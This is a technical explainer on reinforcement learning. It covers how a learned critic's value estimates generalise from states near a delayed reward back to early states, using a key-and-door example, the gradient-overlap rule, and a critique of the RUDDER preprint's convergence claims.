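# How a learned critic generalises from late states to early ones when reward is delayed

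## Delayed reward and what a critic does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, which is often zero. The reward is a measure of how well the agent did, but it doesn't indicate what the agent should have done instead. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, considers this the main difference from supervised learning, where the error signal also indicates the direction in which the output should change.

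In many tasks the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem of dividing credit among those actions to Marvin Minsky in 1961. A single success may follow a vast number of decisions, most of them irrelevant, and a longer delay makes it harder to tell whether the decisions caused the outcome or it was luck.

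One way to handle delayed reward is to learn a critic, a function that estimates from the current state how much reward is still to come. (People who train language models call it a value model.) With a good critic, the agent can tell how well it is doing before the end. But the critic has to learn from the same late rewards, and it is not obvious how its estimates for early states become accurate. One possibility is that the critic learns from states near the end that some feature is associated with reward, and then predicts reward wherever that feature appears, including near the start.

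### A key and a door

Suppose an agent performs a task in episodes of 100 steps, where an episode is one run from start to finish. At step 10 the agent passes a key and can pick it up or leave it. At step 100 it reaches a door and receives a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 if it does not. All other rewards are 0, no other choice has any effect, and the agent cannot lose the key. The state consists of the step number and one bit recording whether the agent has the key. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. At first, it picks up the key half the time.

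The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that holds the key at step 11 has a return of 1 from there. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the return is about 0.41, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is less than 0.0001. Heavy discounting therefore removes the delay problem mostly by shrinking the delayed reward to almost nothing. The rest of the example uses $\gamma = 1$.

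The value of a state is the return to expect from it under the current policy $\pi$:

$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathrm{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

From step 11 onwards, the value is 1 with the key and 0 without it. In the first ten states, before the choice, it is 0.5 because the policy picks up the key in half of all episodes. This value depends on the policy as well as the task. As the agent gets better at picking up the key, the value of those ten states rises towards 1, and the critic has to update its estimates to match.

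So the true value changes only once in an episode, just after step 10 and about 90 steps before any reward arrives, and a good critic would reproduce that change.

### Training a critic

Write $V(s)$ for the critic's estimate and let it start at 0 everywhere. The Monte Carlo rule waits until the episode is over and then moves the estimate for each visited state towards the return that actually followed:

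$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. For a fixed policy, a plain average of all past returns would also work. A constant $\alpha$ gives older episodes less weight, which suits a policy that keeps changing.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It moves the estimate towards the next reward plus the critic's own estimate of the next state:

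$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The quantity $\delta_t$ is the TD error, and using one estimate as the target for another is called bootstrapping. The target may be as wrong as the estimate it corrects, but it tends to be a little more accurate because it includes one real reward that the old estimate did not. Barto compares this to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Under fairly general conditions, the estimates converge to the true values.

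He also works through a case in which a monkey must reach for a morsel of food, pick it up and bring it to its mouth, with reward only at the end. In the first successful trial, the TD error is zero at every step until the food arrives, and only the prediction for the moment just before rises. In the next successful trial, that higher prediction produces a positive TD error one step earlier, and the error at the end shrinks. The increase reaches one step further back with each success, until every event is as predicted and learning stops. In the key and door example, this means 90 successful episodes before the estimate at step 11 changes.

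Most practical methods sit somewhere between these two rules, at a point set by a number $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The target is then

$$G_t^{\lambda} = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,[\,(1-\lambda)\,V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\,]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the TD target, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the observed return. When the delay is long, a $\lambda$ close to 1 can still give a target quite different from the Monte Carlo one. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward at the door enters the target for step 11 with a weight of $0.95^{89}$, or about 1 percent. The rest of the target consists of the critic's estimates for the steps in between.

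### How the critic trains the policy

The policy needs to know which actions were better than usual. Write $q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage of the action is

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = q^{\pi}(s,a) - v^{\pi}(s)$$

At step 10, picking up the key has an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ and leaving it has an advantage of $-0.5$. At every other step, all advantages are zero.

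A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi(a \mid s;\theta)$, which makes the chosen action more probable, and scales each change by an estimate of how good the action was. Without a critic, this estimate can be the return. After a successful episode, the method then scales the changes for all 100 actions by the same return, although 99 of them had nothing to do with the success. The changes from these 99 actions cancel out on average, but only over many episodes.

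A critic can give the policy a much more precise training signal. In Barto's actor-critic architecture, the TD error trains the "actor", which is the policy. A positive error makes the action just taken more likely, a negative error makes it less likely, and an error of zero leaves its probability unchanged. If the critic is right, the TD error when the agent picks up the key is $0 + V(s_{11}) - V(s_{10}) = 1 - 0.5$, which equals the advantage and is available immediately. Current methods often use generalised advantage estimation, which also adds in the TD errors of later steps, weighting the error $k$ steps later by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. The same $\lambda$ can therefore be used for both the critic's targets and the policy's training signal.

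In the example, the one-step TD error for picking up the key depends heavily on the critic's estimate for step 11 with the key in hand. The error does not reinforce picking up the key until this estimate is high enough, and the policy update is the same whether or not the estimate is well founded.

### Three ways for a late reward to reach an early estimate

The simplest way is to train the critic's estimate for an early state on the observed return. After an episode that ends with a reward of 1, Monte Carlo training moves the estimate at step 11 towards 1. This involves no generalisation, since a table with one entry per state would do the same. High early estimates in a critic trained on Monte Carlo targets are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that anything carried over from late states to early ones.

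Bootstrapping passes values back from each state to the one before it, as with Barto's monkey. This also works in a table, but it needs repeated visits to the states in between, and many visits if $\lambda$ is low.

Shared features are a different matter, because they require a critic that is not a table. Suppose the critic is a weighted sum of features,

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i(s),$$

which is the form Barto uses, and suppose one feature, $x_{\text{key}}$, is 1 whenever the agent holds the key. A successful episode ends, and an update at step 100 raises the weights of the features present there, $w_{\text{key}}$ among them. The same weight enters the estimate at step 11. So that estimate rises in the same moment, even if the update used no data from step 11 and no values have passed through the 88 steps in between. This is bridging: the critic predicts a distant reward in an early state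 because that state has features in common with states near the reward. In a neural network the features are learned and nobody writes them down in advance, but the principle is the same.

A table cannot generalise from one state to another, which is easiest to see when it too is written as a weighted sum. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), develops the theory for tables before turning to function approximation. An overview with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), connects the two by describing a table as a linear critic in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others. Because the states share no features, updating the estimate for one leaves the others unchanged. When states do share features, one update shifts the estimates of many states. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement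 Learning* (2025) describes this as a dilemma, because it makes exact convergence difficult but can also speed up learning where the states are similar.

The idea that prediction rests on similarity is old. Barto calls a prediction "a kind of recollection" of what followed in the same situation or in similar ones. He adds that the input must be rich enough for the critic to detect situations with the same or similar futures. In his worked example, the similarity is between the same moment in two different trials, but bridging needs similarity between two different moments, perhaps far apart, in one episode. His condition about futures still applies, and the key meets it because holding the key is worth 1 at both step 11 and step 100.

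Bridging is not enough on its own, even in this favourable example. The agent does not hold the key in the first ten states, so the key feature cannot raise the estimate there to its true value of 0.5. The critic needs observed returns or bootstrapping for those states. The critic must also be able to detect the key. If its input is a picture of the screen and the screen does not show what the agent carries, steps 11 and 100 have nothing useful in common unless the critic has some memory of the pickup. Step 100 also has features that step 11 lacks, such as a door in view, and the more of the reward the update attributes to the door, the less it raises the estimate at step 11.

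A neural critic with $\lambda$ at 0.95 learns in all three ways at once, which is the main difficulty in measuring how much bridging contributes. A convincing test has to remove the other two, for instance by checking the critic's estimates for early states that were absent from training, or by training a table on the same episodes and targets and comparing its estimates with the critic's.

### The claim in RUDDER

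In the introduction to the first version of their preprint *RUDDER* (June 2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues write that critics bridge time intervals when the states associated with reward are similar to states from many steps earlier. In their example, a learned function predicts a large reward in the last states of an episode whenever a particular feature is present. The function can then "generalize this correlation to the beginning of an episode" and predict a high reward for early states with the same feature.

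In the key-and-door example, the function is $V$ and the feature is the key bit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues claim only that a critic can bridge the delay this way. They give no figure for how often or how strongly it happens, and they leave open whether the early prediction is correct. As examples of such critics, they cite DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates action values with a neural network, and A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel. They report no measurement of bridging in either.

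The passage comes from a review of what existing methods can do about delayed reward, shortly before the paper proposes its own method, which moves the reward to the steps that earned it. People proposing a rival method have little reason to overstate what critics can do, which counts slightly in the claim's favour. But they also had no need to test the claim, and the main text contains no experiment that isolates the effect. A revision of the preprint moves the three sentences from the introduction to an appendix on related work.

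Arjona-Medina and colleagues divide learning from a delayed reward into three phases, in which the agent discovers the reward, retains the information about it, and learns how to obtain it again. Bridging the delay can help only with the third phase. Until an episode has ended with the agent at the door holding the key, the critic has no correlation between key and reward to generalise.

An appendix to the preprint also discusses a key and a door, for another purpose. In its example, a bit in the state always indicates whether the agent has the key, so a network can predict the reward from the last step alone. That bit lets a critic bridge the delay, but it is a problem for the preprint's method, because a network that can read the bit at the end doesn't have to store when the agent picked up the key. The method therefore gives the network the differences between successive states, in which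 the key bit is zero except at the step where the agent takes the key.

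## How an update at the end of an episode changes predictions at the start

In the key-and-door example, an update at step 100 also raised the estimate at step 11, because the agent holds the key at both steps. A short calculation gives the size of that change for any critic that learns by gradient descent.

### The overlap rule

Write $\theta$ for the critic's parameters, which in a linear critic are the feature weights. An update on a late state $s_L$ changes them to

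$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta V(s_L)$$

Here $\delta$ is the target minus the current estimate. The gradient $\nabla_\theta V(s_L)$ gives the rate at which the estimate for $s_L$ changes as each parameter increases. At the last step of an episode there is no next state to bootstrap from, so $\delta$ is the final reward minus the estimate, and the Monte Carlo and TD updates are the same.

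The estimate for an early state $s_E$ depends on the same parameters. For a small step, it changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$V_{\theta'}(s_E) - V_{\theta}(s_E) \approx \alpha\,\delta\,k(s_E, s_L), \qquad k(s_E, s_L) = \nabla_\theta V(s_E)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta V(s_L)$$

The inner product $k$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when both estimates depend strongly on the same parameters in the same direction, and it is 0 when they share no parameters, as in a table. The formula does not include the number of steps between the two states, so a critic can generalise across a long delay as easily as a short one.

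*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derives this rule for critics that estimate the values of actions. Elsewhere in machine learning, $k$ is called the neural tangent kernel. The paper also shows that the rule is exact for a linear critic, where $k$ is the sum of the products $x_i(s_E)\,x_i(s_L)$. If every feature is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of features that equal 1 in both states.

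In a neural network, $k$ is a sum over layers. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) gives the formula for very wide networks. Each layer contributes the overlap between the two states' activations going into it, multiplied by the overlap between their backward signals, which measure how strongly the output depends on each unit. The last layer's backward signal is the same in every state, so that layer contributes only the overlap of the last hidden activations, which reflect what the network has learned to detect. In the limit of infinite width, training hardly moves the activations from their random starting values, so an update would carry over only between states that the network already represented similarly before training. In networks of practical size, training does change the activations, and $k$ changes with them. If the key is a few pixels among thousands, two states that both contain it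 may at first have little overlap due to the key, and much more once some unit responds to it.

An update usually covers many states at once, and then the changes add up:

$$\Delta V(s_E) \approx \alpha \sum_j \rho(s_j)\,\delta_j\,k(s_E, s_j)$$

where $\rho(s_j)$ is the share of training data that comes from state $s_j$. If $s_E$ is itself in the data, its own error is one of the terms. Bridging therefore matters most early in training, before the early states have received much correction of their own, and for states that the data leave out.

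The rule gives the size of the change but not whether it is an improvement. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call the inner product of two gradients interference, and they distinguish the interference between two estimates, which is $k$, from the interference between two losses. If the loss is half the squared error, the second quantity works out as

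$$\rho_{E,L} = \delta_E\,\delta_L\,k(s_E, s_L)$$

where $\delta_E$ is the error at the early state and $\delta_L$ the error at the late one. With positive overlap, the late update helps the early estimate if the two errors have the same sign and harms it if they have opposite signs. If the true value at step 11 is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0, a reward at the door first pushes the estimate in the right direction. Once the estimate has passed 0.2, every further push makes it worse, even if $k$ stays the same.

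When values are stored in a table, updates that follow the equations relating each value to the next can only reduce the error, but Kaelbling (1996), in *Delayed Reward*, notes that this guarantee disappears once values generalise across states.

### Two features and a few updates

The linear critic in this example has two features, one for holding the key and one for being at the door. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and there is no discounting. The critic updates only on the last state of each episode, so no early state gets an update from an observed return or a bootstrapped target.

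In the first episode, the agent reaches the door with the key and receives a reward of 1. The estimate was 0, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. The estimate at step 11, where the agent has the key but is not at the door, is now 0.5. The overlap rule gives the same number because the two states have one feature in common, and $0.5 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.5$. The door state has an overlap of 2 with itself, so its estimate rises from 0 to 1.

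In the second episode, the agent arrives without the key. The critic predicts 0.5 because of the door, the reward is 0, and the weight for the door falls to 0.25. The weight for the key does not change, because this state does not contain the key. Alternating the two kinds of episode gives:

| Episode | Last state | Estimate before | Reward | Error | Key weight after | Door weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
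| 1 | key and door | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | door only | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | key and door | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4 | door only | 0.375 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |

Each further pair of episodes reduces the door weight by a quarter. After ten pairs the door weight is about 0.02 and the other weight is about 0.96. In the limit they are 0 and 1, and the critic predicts exactly the right value for every state from step 11 onwards, although it has been updated only on the last of those states.

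The critic needs unrewarded episodes, in which the agent reaches the door without the key, to learn that the door alone is worth nothing. If the critic were trained only on successful episodes, the weights would stay at 0.5 and 0.5, because the prediction at the door would already be correct and there would be no error to learn from.

### From the critic to the policy

At step 10 the agent has no key and is not at the door, so the estimate stays at 0. After the first rewarded episode, picking up the key immediately produces a TD error of $0 + 0.5 - 0 = +0.5$, and leaving it produces an error of 0. Once the weights have converged, these errors are 1 and 0.

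Both errors are 0.5 above the true advantages because the critic still values step 10 at 0 instead of 0.5. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that subtracting the estimate for the current state adds no bias to the policy gradient, even if that estimate is wrong. The policy learns from the difference between the two actions, which is 1 whether it is calculated from the errors or from the true advantages.

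The overlap rule can be applied to this signal as well. After an update on $s_L$, the TD error for picking up the key changes by

$$\Delta\delta_{10} \approx \alpha\,\delta_L\,[\,k(s_{11}, s_L) - k(s_{10}, s_L)\,]$$

Features shared equally by all states cancel out when the critic's values before and after the key pickup are compared. For instance, if the critic has a constant term, a reward at the door can raise every early estimate by the same amount, and the policy learns nothing from the change. High early values are therefore weak evidence that the critic has generalised usefully from late states to early ones. A jump in value at the step where the agent takes the key would be better evidence.

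$\lambda$ determines how much the policy depends on the bridge. Suppose $\lambda = 0.95$ and the critic predicts 0 everywhere. In a rewarded episode, the estimated advantage of picking up the key is $0.95^{90}$, or about 0.01. After a single update at the door, it is about 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated advantage is the observed return minus the critic's estimate at step 10, so the critic's predictions for later steps don't affect it. Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ adds no bias however wrong the critic is, but results in high variance, whereas a lower $\lambda$ lets the critic's errors bias the policy.

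Setting $\lambda = 1$ avoids the critic's errors only when episodes are complete. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that when training data stop partway through an episode, the advantage estimate includes the critic's value at the cutoff. If the data end at step 60, the estimated advantage of picking up the key is $V(s_{60}) - V(s_{10})$ even at $\lambda = 1$, so it depends entirely on the critic.

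We can also understand the bridge by treating each TD error as a reward. Reward shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Schulman and colleagues point out that if $\Phi$ is the critic, the shaped reward is the TD error. With the final weights of 1 and 0, the shaped reward is 1 for picking up the key and 0 at every other step, including at the door, where the prediction of 1 cancels the actual reward. In effect, the critic has moved the reward 90 steps earlier in the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues want the same result from their own method, which they distinguish from shaping because shaping keeps the original late reward. That reward does remain here, and it is cancelled only because the critic predicts it correctly.

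If the critic is wrong, it moves reward to the wrong steps. The total over an episode is still correct because later errors compensate, but $\lambda$ discounts this compensation. If the critic predicts 1 after the pickup and the episode then fails, the pickup gets +1 immediately, while the correction of −1 comes 90 steps later with a weight of 0.01.

### When most agents with the key never reach the door

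In a harder version of the task, the agent has to find the door after picking up the key. Under the current policy, only 2 out of 10 agents with the key are at the door at step 100. The other 8 still have the key but receive nothing. The true value of having the key at step 11 is now 0.2.

If the critic still updates only on states at the door, it learns the same weights as before, 1 and 0, because the reward there is still 1 with the key and 0 without it. It therefore assigns a value of 1 to having the key at step 11, which is five times the correct value. The failed episodes could correct this, but they don't end at the door, so they never enter the training data.

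Including the last states of the failed episodes, where the agent has the key but gets no reward, can produce the opposite error. Suppose the critic also has a third feature, for both holding the key and being at the door. It can then fit every last state perfectly by putting a weight of 1 on the combination and 0 on the key alone. The estimate at step 11 is now 0, which is too low. The correct estimate is 0.2, because 2 of the 10 last states with the key bring a reward, but a critic that can tell these states apart does not average over them.

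A critic whose only feature is whether the agent holds the key must make the same prediction for every state in which the agent holds it. Suppose the critic trains on the observed returns of all these states, 90 per episode, from step 11 to step 100. The return is 1 in 2 out of 10 episodes and 0 in the rest, so the best single prediction is the average, 0.2. This is correct at step 11 but too low at the door, where the true value is 1. Only 2 of every 900 training states are at the door with the key, so they hardly affect the average, despite the large error there.

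One-step TD learning also settles at 0.2, though for a different reason. With only one feature, the estimates before and after each step both equal the weight $w$, so the TD error is 0 from step 11 to step 99. Errors occur only at the end, where they are $1 - w$ in 2 episodes and $-w$ in the other 8, so they sum to zero when $w = 0.2$.

The result also depends on whether step 100 counts as a real ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that when a time limit exists only to make training convenient, the critic should bootstrap from the state in which time ran out. The 8 failures would then produce an error of $w - w = 0$, so only the successes would change the weight, and it would rise to 1. A weight of 1 is correct if all of these agents would find the door with more time. If the limit is part of the task, it is the same overestimate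 as before.

No training method can make the key-only critic accurate both early and late in the episode. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) proves that if a critic's input is the same for two amounts of remaining time, its error for at least one of them is at least half the difference between their true values. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any two states that give the critic the same input. With true values of 0.2 and 1, the larger error is at least 0.4. Training the critic to predict the average value raises that error to 0.8, because early states are much more common.

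Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small grid with two goals that give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and episodes last at most three steps. Their standard agent uses a table with one entry for each position and action, so its estimates at a position are the same at every time step. The cells next to the two goals correctly converge to 49 and 19. Bootstrapping then passes part of this value to cells from which the agent cannot reach a goal in time, so the agent heads for a goal anyway. Monte Carlo targets avoid this particular error because they use complete returns, but a critic trained on them still gives the same estimates however much time is left.

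Neural critics have the same weakness. Pardo and colleagues compared two agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic method, on a simulated balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps. The critic that received the remaining time as an input learned to predict lower returns as the limit approached, while the standard critic learned to predict the same return throughout the episode.

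### Conditions for a correct bridge

For a single reward at the end and no discounting, the error of a bridge has a simple form. Let $m_1$ be the average reward in the late states from which the critic learned about the feature, and $m_0$ the average reward in episodes that end any other way. If an agent in the early state $s_E$ reaches one of those late states with probability $p$, then

$$v^{\pi}(s_E) = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

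If a critic applies its late prediction unchanged to the early state, it predicts $m_1$, which is too high by $(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$. In the original task, $p = 1$ and the error is 0. When 2 out of 10 agents arrive, $p = 0.2$ and the error is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$.

For a feature to link the reward to an early prediction, it has to be present in the early state in a form the critic can detect, and it has to last until the reward or affect what happens later. If the agent holds a key at step 11 but uses it up at a gate on step 50, the last state does not contain the key, so an update there cannot raise the estimate at step 11 through that feature. The key still matters, but the critic has to learn this in two stages, for example by bootstrapping from states behind the open gate.

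The policy must also be about as likely to finish from the early state as from the late one, or the critic must be able to infer the difference from other features, such as the distance to the door. With discounting, the key is worth less at step 11 than at the door even if every agent succeeds, so the critic needs some indication of the remaining time to predict the value correctly.

The critic's overestimate of the key's value can become correct, because $p$ depends on the policy. As the agent gets better at finding the door, the true value of the key rises from 0.2 towards 1. The overestimate may even help by keeping the agent picking up keys while it learns the rest of the route. But the states at the door contain no information about whether the agent can learn the rest of the route, and if it can't, the overestimate persists until the early states receive targets of their own.

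Large overlaps also put a critic outside some known guarantees of stable learning. Achiam and colleagues prove that linear Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of the best available action, converges if each state-action pair's overlap with all the others is small compared with its overlap with itself. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal amounts of data from every pair, the overlaps with all the others may add up to only about 0.5 percent of the pair's overlap with itself. A critic that bridges cannot meet this condition. In the two-feature example, step 11 overlaps with step 100 as much as with itself. Such a critic may still converge, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Achiam and colleagues call it extremely restrictive. They nevertheless regard aggressive generalisation as a cause of instability, and they designed their algorithm, PreQN, to cancel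 it between the states of a training batch. PreQN matched or beat the best methods of the time on simulated robot tasks, but those tasks give a reward at nearly every step, so there was little delay to bridge and suppressing generalisation could do little harm.

### How the failures affect the advantage

A critic can assign early states values that are too high or too low, or fail to distinguish early states from late ones. It can also assign value to something that accompanies the reward without causing it.

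Suppose the original task, in which every agent reaches the door, also has a lamp that is on at the door whenever the agent arrives with the key. The key and the lamp then always occur together in the last states. If all weights start at 0, the key and the lamp receive equal credit, and the weights for key, door and lamp approach 0.5, 0 and 0.5. If a switch near the start turns on an identical lamp for one step, pressing it raises the critic's estimate by 0.5 but has no effect on the reward. Training on the early states would correct this error, because pressing the switch does not increase the observed return. More training on the last states would not correct it, because none of them has the lamp without the key.

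This is close to what Achiam and colleagues call extrapolation error. The estimated values of states and actions missing from the data change only through generalisation, and bootstrapping then spreads any errors to other states. They describe a possible feedback loop in which a slight upward bias in these values makes other estimates too high, which raises these values further. The risk is greatest when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates by trying the actions. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which deals with that setting, uses the same overlap rule to explain how one update can significantly change the value of an action missing from the data.

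The table shows how each failure affects a choice between two actions. Each number is the expected difference between the two actions' advantage estimates, without discounting. The last row uses the critic whose only feature is the key, and the choice is a final turn at step 99 that takes the agent to the door or away from it.

| Failure | Choice | Estimate at λ = 0 | Estimate at λ = 0.95 | True difference |
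|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early value too high (2 in 10 arrive) | take the key or leave it | 1 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Early value too low (critic has seen only successes) | take the key or leave it | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Lamp accompanies the reward | press the switch or not | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Early and late look the same | turn towards the door or away | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.95, errors at the lamp and the final turn are almost harmless, because the compensating error comes one step later, when the lamp goes out and the estimate drops again or when the reward arrives and exceeds the prediction, and it counts for 95 percent. Errors about the key last for the whole delay, and $\lambda$ hardly reduces them. A lamp that stayed on for 50 steps would also be a serious problem.

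In the rows about the key, the estimate has the wrong size but the right sign, so the policy still learns to pick up the key. The sign is right only because leaving the key is worth nothing. Suppose an agent that leaves the key can instead collect a guaranteed reward of 0.5, and the critic values this option correctly. When 2 out of 10 agents reach the door, taking the key is worse by 0.3, but the one-step signal favours it by 0.5. An early value that is too low can also reverse the choice. If every agent with the key succeeds and the alternative is worth 0.7, taking the key is better by 0.3, but a critic that values it at 0.5 makes it look worse by 0.2.

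## What theory proves about speed and error

Generalising from late states to early ones matters only if a critic that doesn't do it learns slowly or inaccurately. The RUDDER preprint claims that when reward is delayed, TD learning is too slow and observed returns vary too much to give accurate estimates. Its proofs deal with values stored in a table, so they describe learning without generalisation.

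### How long a table takes

Theorem 2 in the first version of the preprint applies to a table that starts at 0 and a reward that arrives only at the end. The entry for a state $i$ steps before the last receives its first update no earlier than episode $i$, and that update is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward. Step 11 in the key-and-door example is 89 steps before the door, so with a step size of 0.1 its first update is $10^{-90}$ times the reward. From this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that TD learning needs "exponentially many updates" to correct its error, meaning exponential in the length of the delay.

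The conclusion doesn't follow, because the size of the first update says little about the later ones. Suppose the agent always takes the key and follows the same route to the door. Let $V_n(j)$ be the estimate after $n$ episodes for the state $j$ steps before the last. One-step TD then gives

$$V_n(j) = (1-\alpha)\,V_{n-1}(j) + \alpha\,V_{n-1}(j-1)$$

where the reward of 1 takes the place of $V_{n-1}(-1)$. The probability of getting at least $j+1$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$ obeys the same equation. The estimate therefore equals that probability, and it reaches one half when the expected number of heads, $\alpha n$, is about $j+1$. This takes about $(j+1)/\alpha$ episodes, which is proportional to the delay. For step 11 the figure is 900:

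| Episodes | Estimate at step 11 (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 90 | $10^{-90}$ |
| 700 | 0.01 |
| 800 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 |
| 1,100 | 0.98 |

Each episode updates about as many states as there are steps in the delay, so the number of individual updates grows with the square of the delay. This makes learning slow, but much faster than if the number of updates grew exponentially.

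The speed of learning depends heavily on the step size. If a table uses a step size of $1/i$ for its $i$th update, which is a plain average, the expected number of heads after $n$ episodes is only about $\ln n$. Reaching 90 takes on the order of $10^{39}$ episodes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Q-learning is exponentially slow with this schedule, so their phrase is right for shrinking step sizes. In the 2019 version, where the theorem is numbered A8, they also concede that growth is only "superquadratic" with a fixed step size and a fixed sequence of states. They say they mean the general case, in which the agent follows random sequences. But the proof of A8 is unchanged and still gives only the size of the first update.

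Random sequences can make a table exponentially slow. Suppose the agent turns left or right at random on each of the 89 steps after step 11, and every sequence of turns leads to a different state. There are then $2^{89}$ possible last states, and one-step TD can pass a reward back from one of them only if the agent reaches it again. A critic that reads the key bit doesn't need the same state to recur. Bridging can therefore help most in the tasks where the exponential claim is true.

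Theorem 2 also covers eligibility traces, the usual way of implementing $\lambda$ step by step. A trace weakens the reward by a factor of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ over $k$ steps, but this doesn't make learning exponentially slow either. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target uses rewards from about 20 steps, on average, before it relies on an estimate. Information about the reward then needs five or six jumps to get from the door to step 11, instead of 90, and the estimate reaches one half after about 50 episodes. With Monte Carlo targets, it reaches one half after seven episodes, however long the delay.

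### The variance of observed returns

Seven episodes are enough for Monte Carlo training only because every return in this example is the same. In the harder version of the task, where 2 in 10 agents with the key reach the door, the return from step 11 is either 1 or 0, with a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that, with a constant step size, the variance of the estimate settles at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of the return, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

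Theorem 3 in the first version concerns where such variance comes from. Write $\nu(s,a)$ for the variance of the return after action $a$ in state $s$. Without discounting,

$$\nu(s,a) = \omega(s,a) + \mathrm{E}[\,\nu(s',a')\,]$$

Here $\omega(s,a)$ is the variance added at this step by a random reward or a random next state and action. The equation passes later variance back to earlier states as a weighted average, with no factor that shrinks it. A single random outcome near the end can therefore affect the returns of many earlier states.

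The theorem counts these states. Suppose $n$ states are affected at one step, each with $c$ predecessors on average, and $N$ states are possible one step earlier. An earlier state has no link to a given affected state with probability $1 - c/N$, and no link to any of them with probability $(1 - c/N)^n$. The expected number affected one step earlier is therefore

$$N - N\,(1 - c/N)^n$$

If each step has 1,000 possible states and each state has three predecessors, one random outcome affects 3 states one step earlier, then 9, 27, 77, 206, 462, 750 and 895 at successively earlier steps, and the number levels off at about 940. According to the preprint's introduction, the total number of affected states "can grow exponentially" with the delay. Its corollary is more exact, with exponential growth at first and linear growth afterwards. With these numbers, the exponential phase of a 90-step delay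 ends after the first five or six steps.

The count also doesn't measure the size of the variance. If the only reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the return can't exceed 0.25, however long the delay. The main difficulty for a table is that it must average out the noise separately for every affected state.

Neither theorem covers a critic with shared features. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that a state's entry changes only when the agent visits that state, and that the update uses only the next state's estimate. The two-feature critic breaks both assumptions, and its estimate for step 11 was already 0.5 after one episode. Theorem 3 is about the returns themselves, so it holds whatever critic trains on them, but a critic with a shared weight doesn't have to average returns separately for each state. The weight pools returns from all the episodes in which the agent had the key, even if no two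 of those episodes passed through the same states. States from the same episode add little, since they all have the same final reward. The preprint therefore has no proof of how fast learning is with bridging, only of how slow it can be without it.

### How far TD can be from the best fit

A critic with fewer weights than there are states usually can't match every true value. Its best fit has the smallest squared error, with each state counted in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Monte Carlo training moves the weights towards this best fit. TD learning generally settles on a different solution, and *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) bounds how much worse that solution can be.

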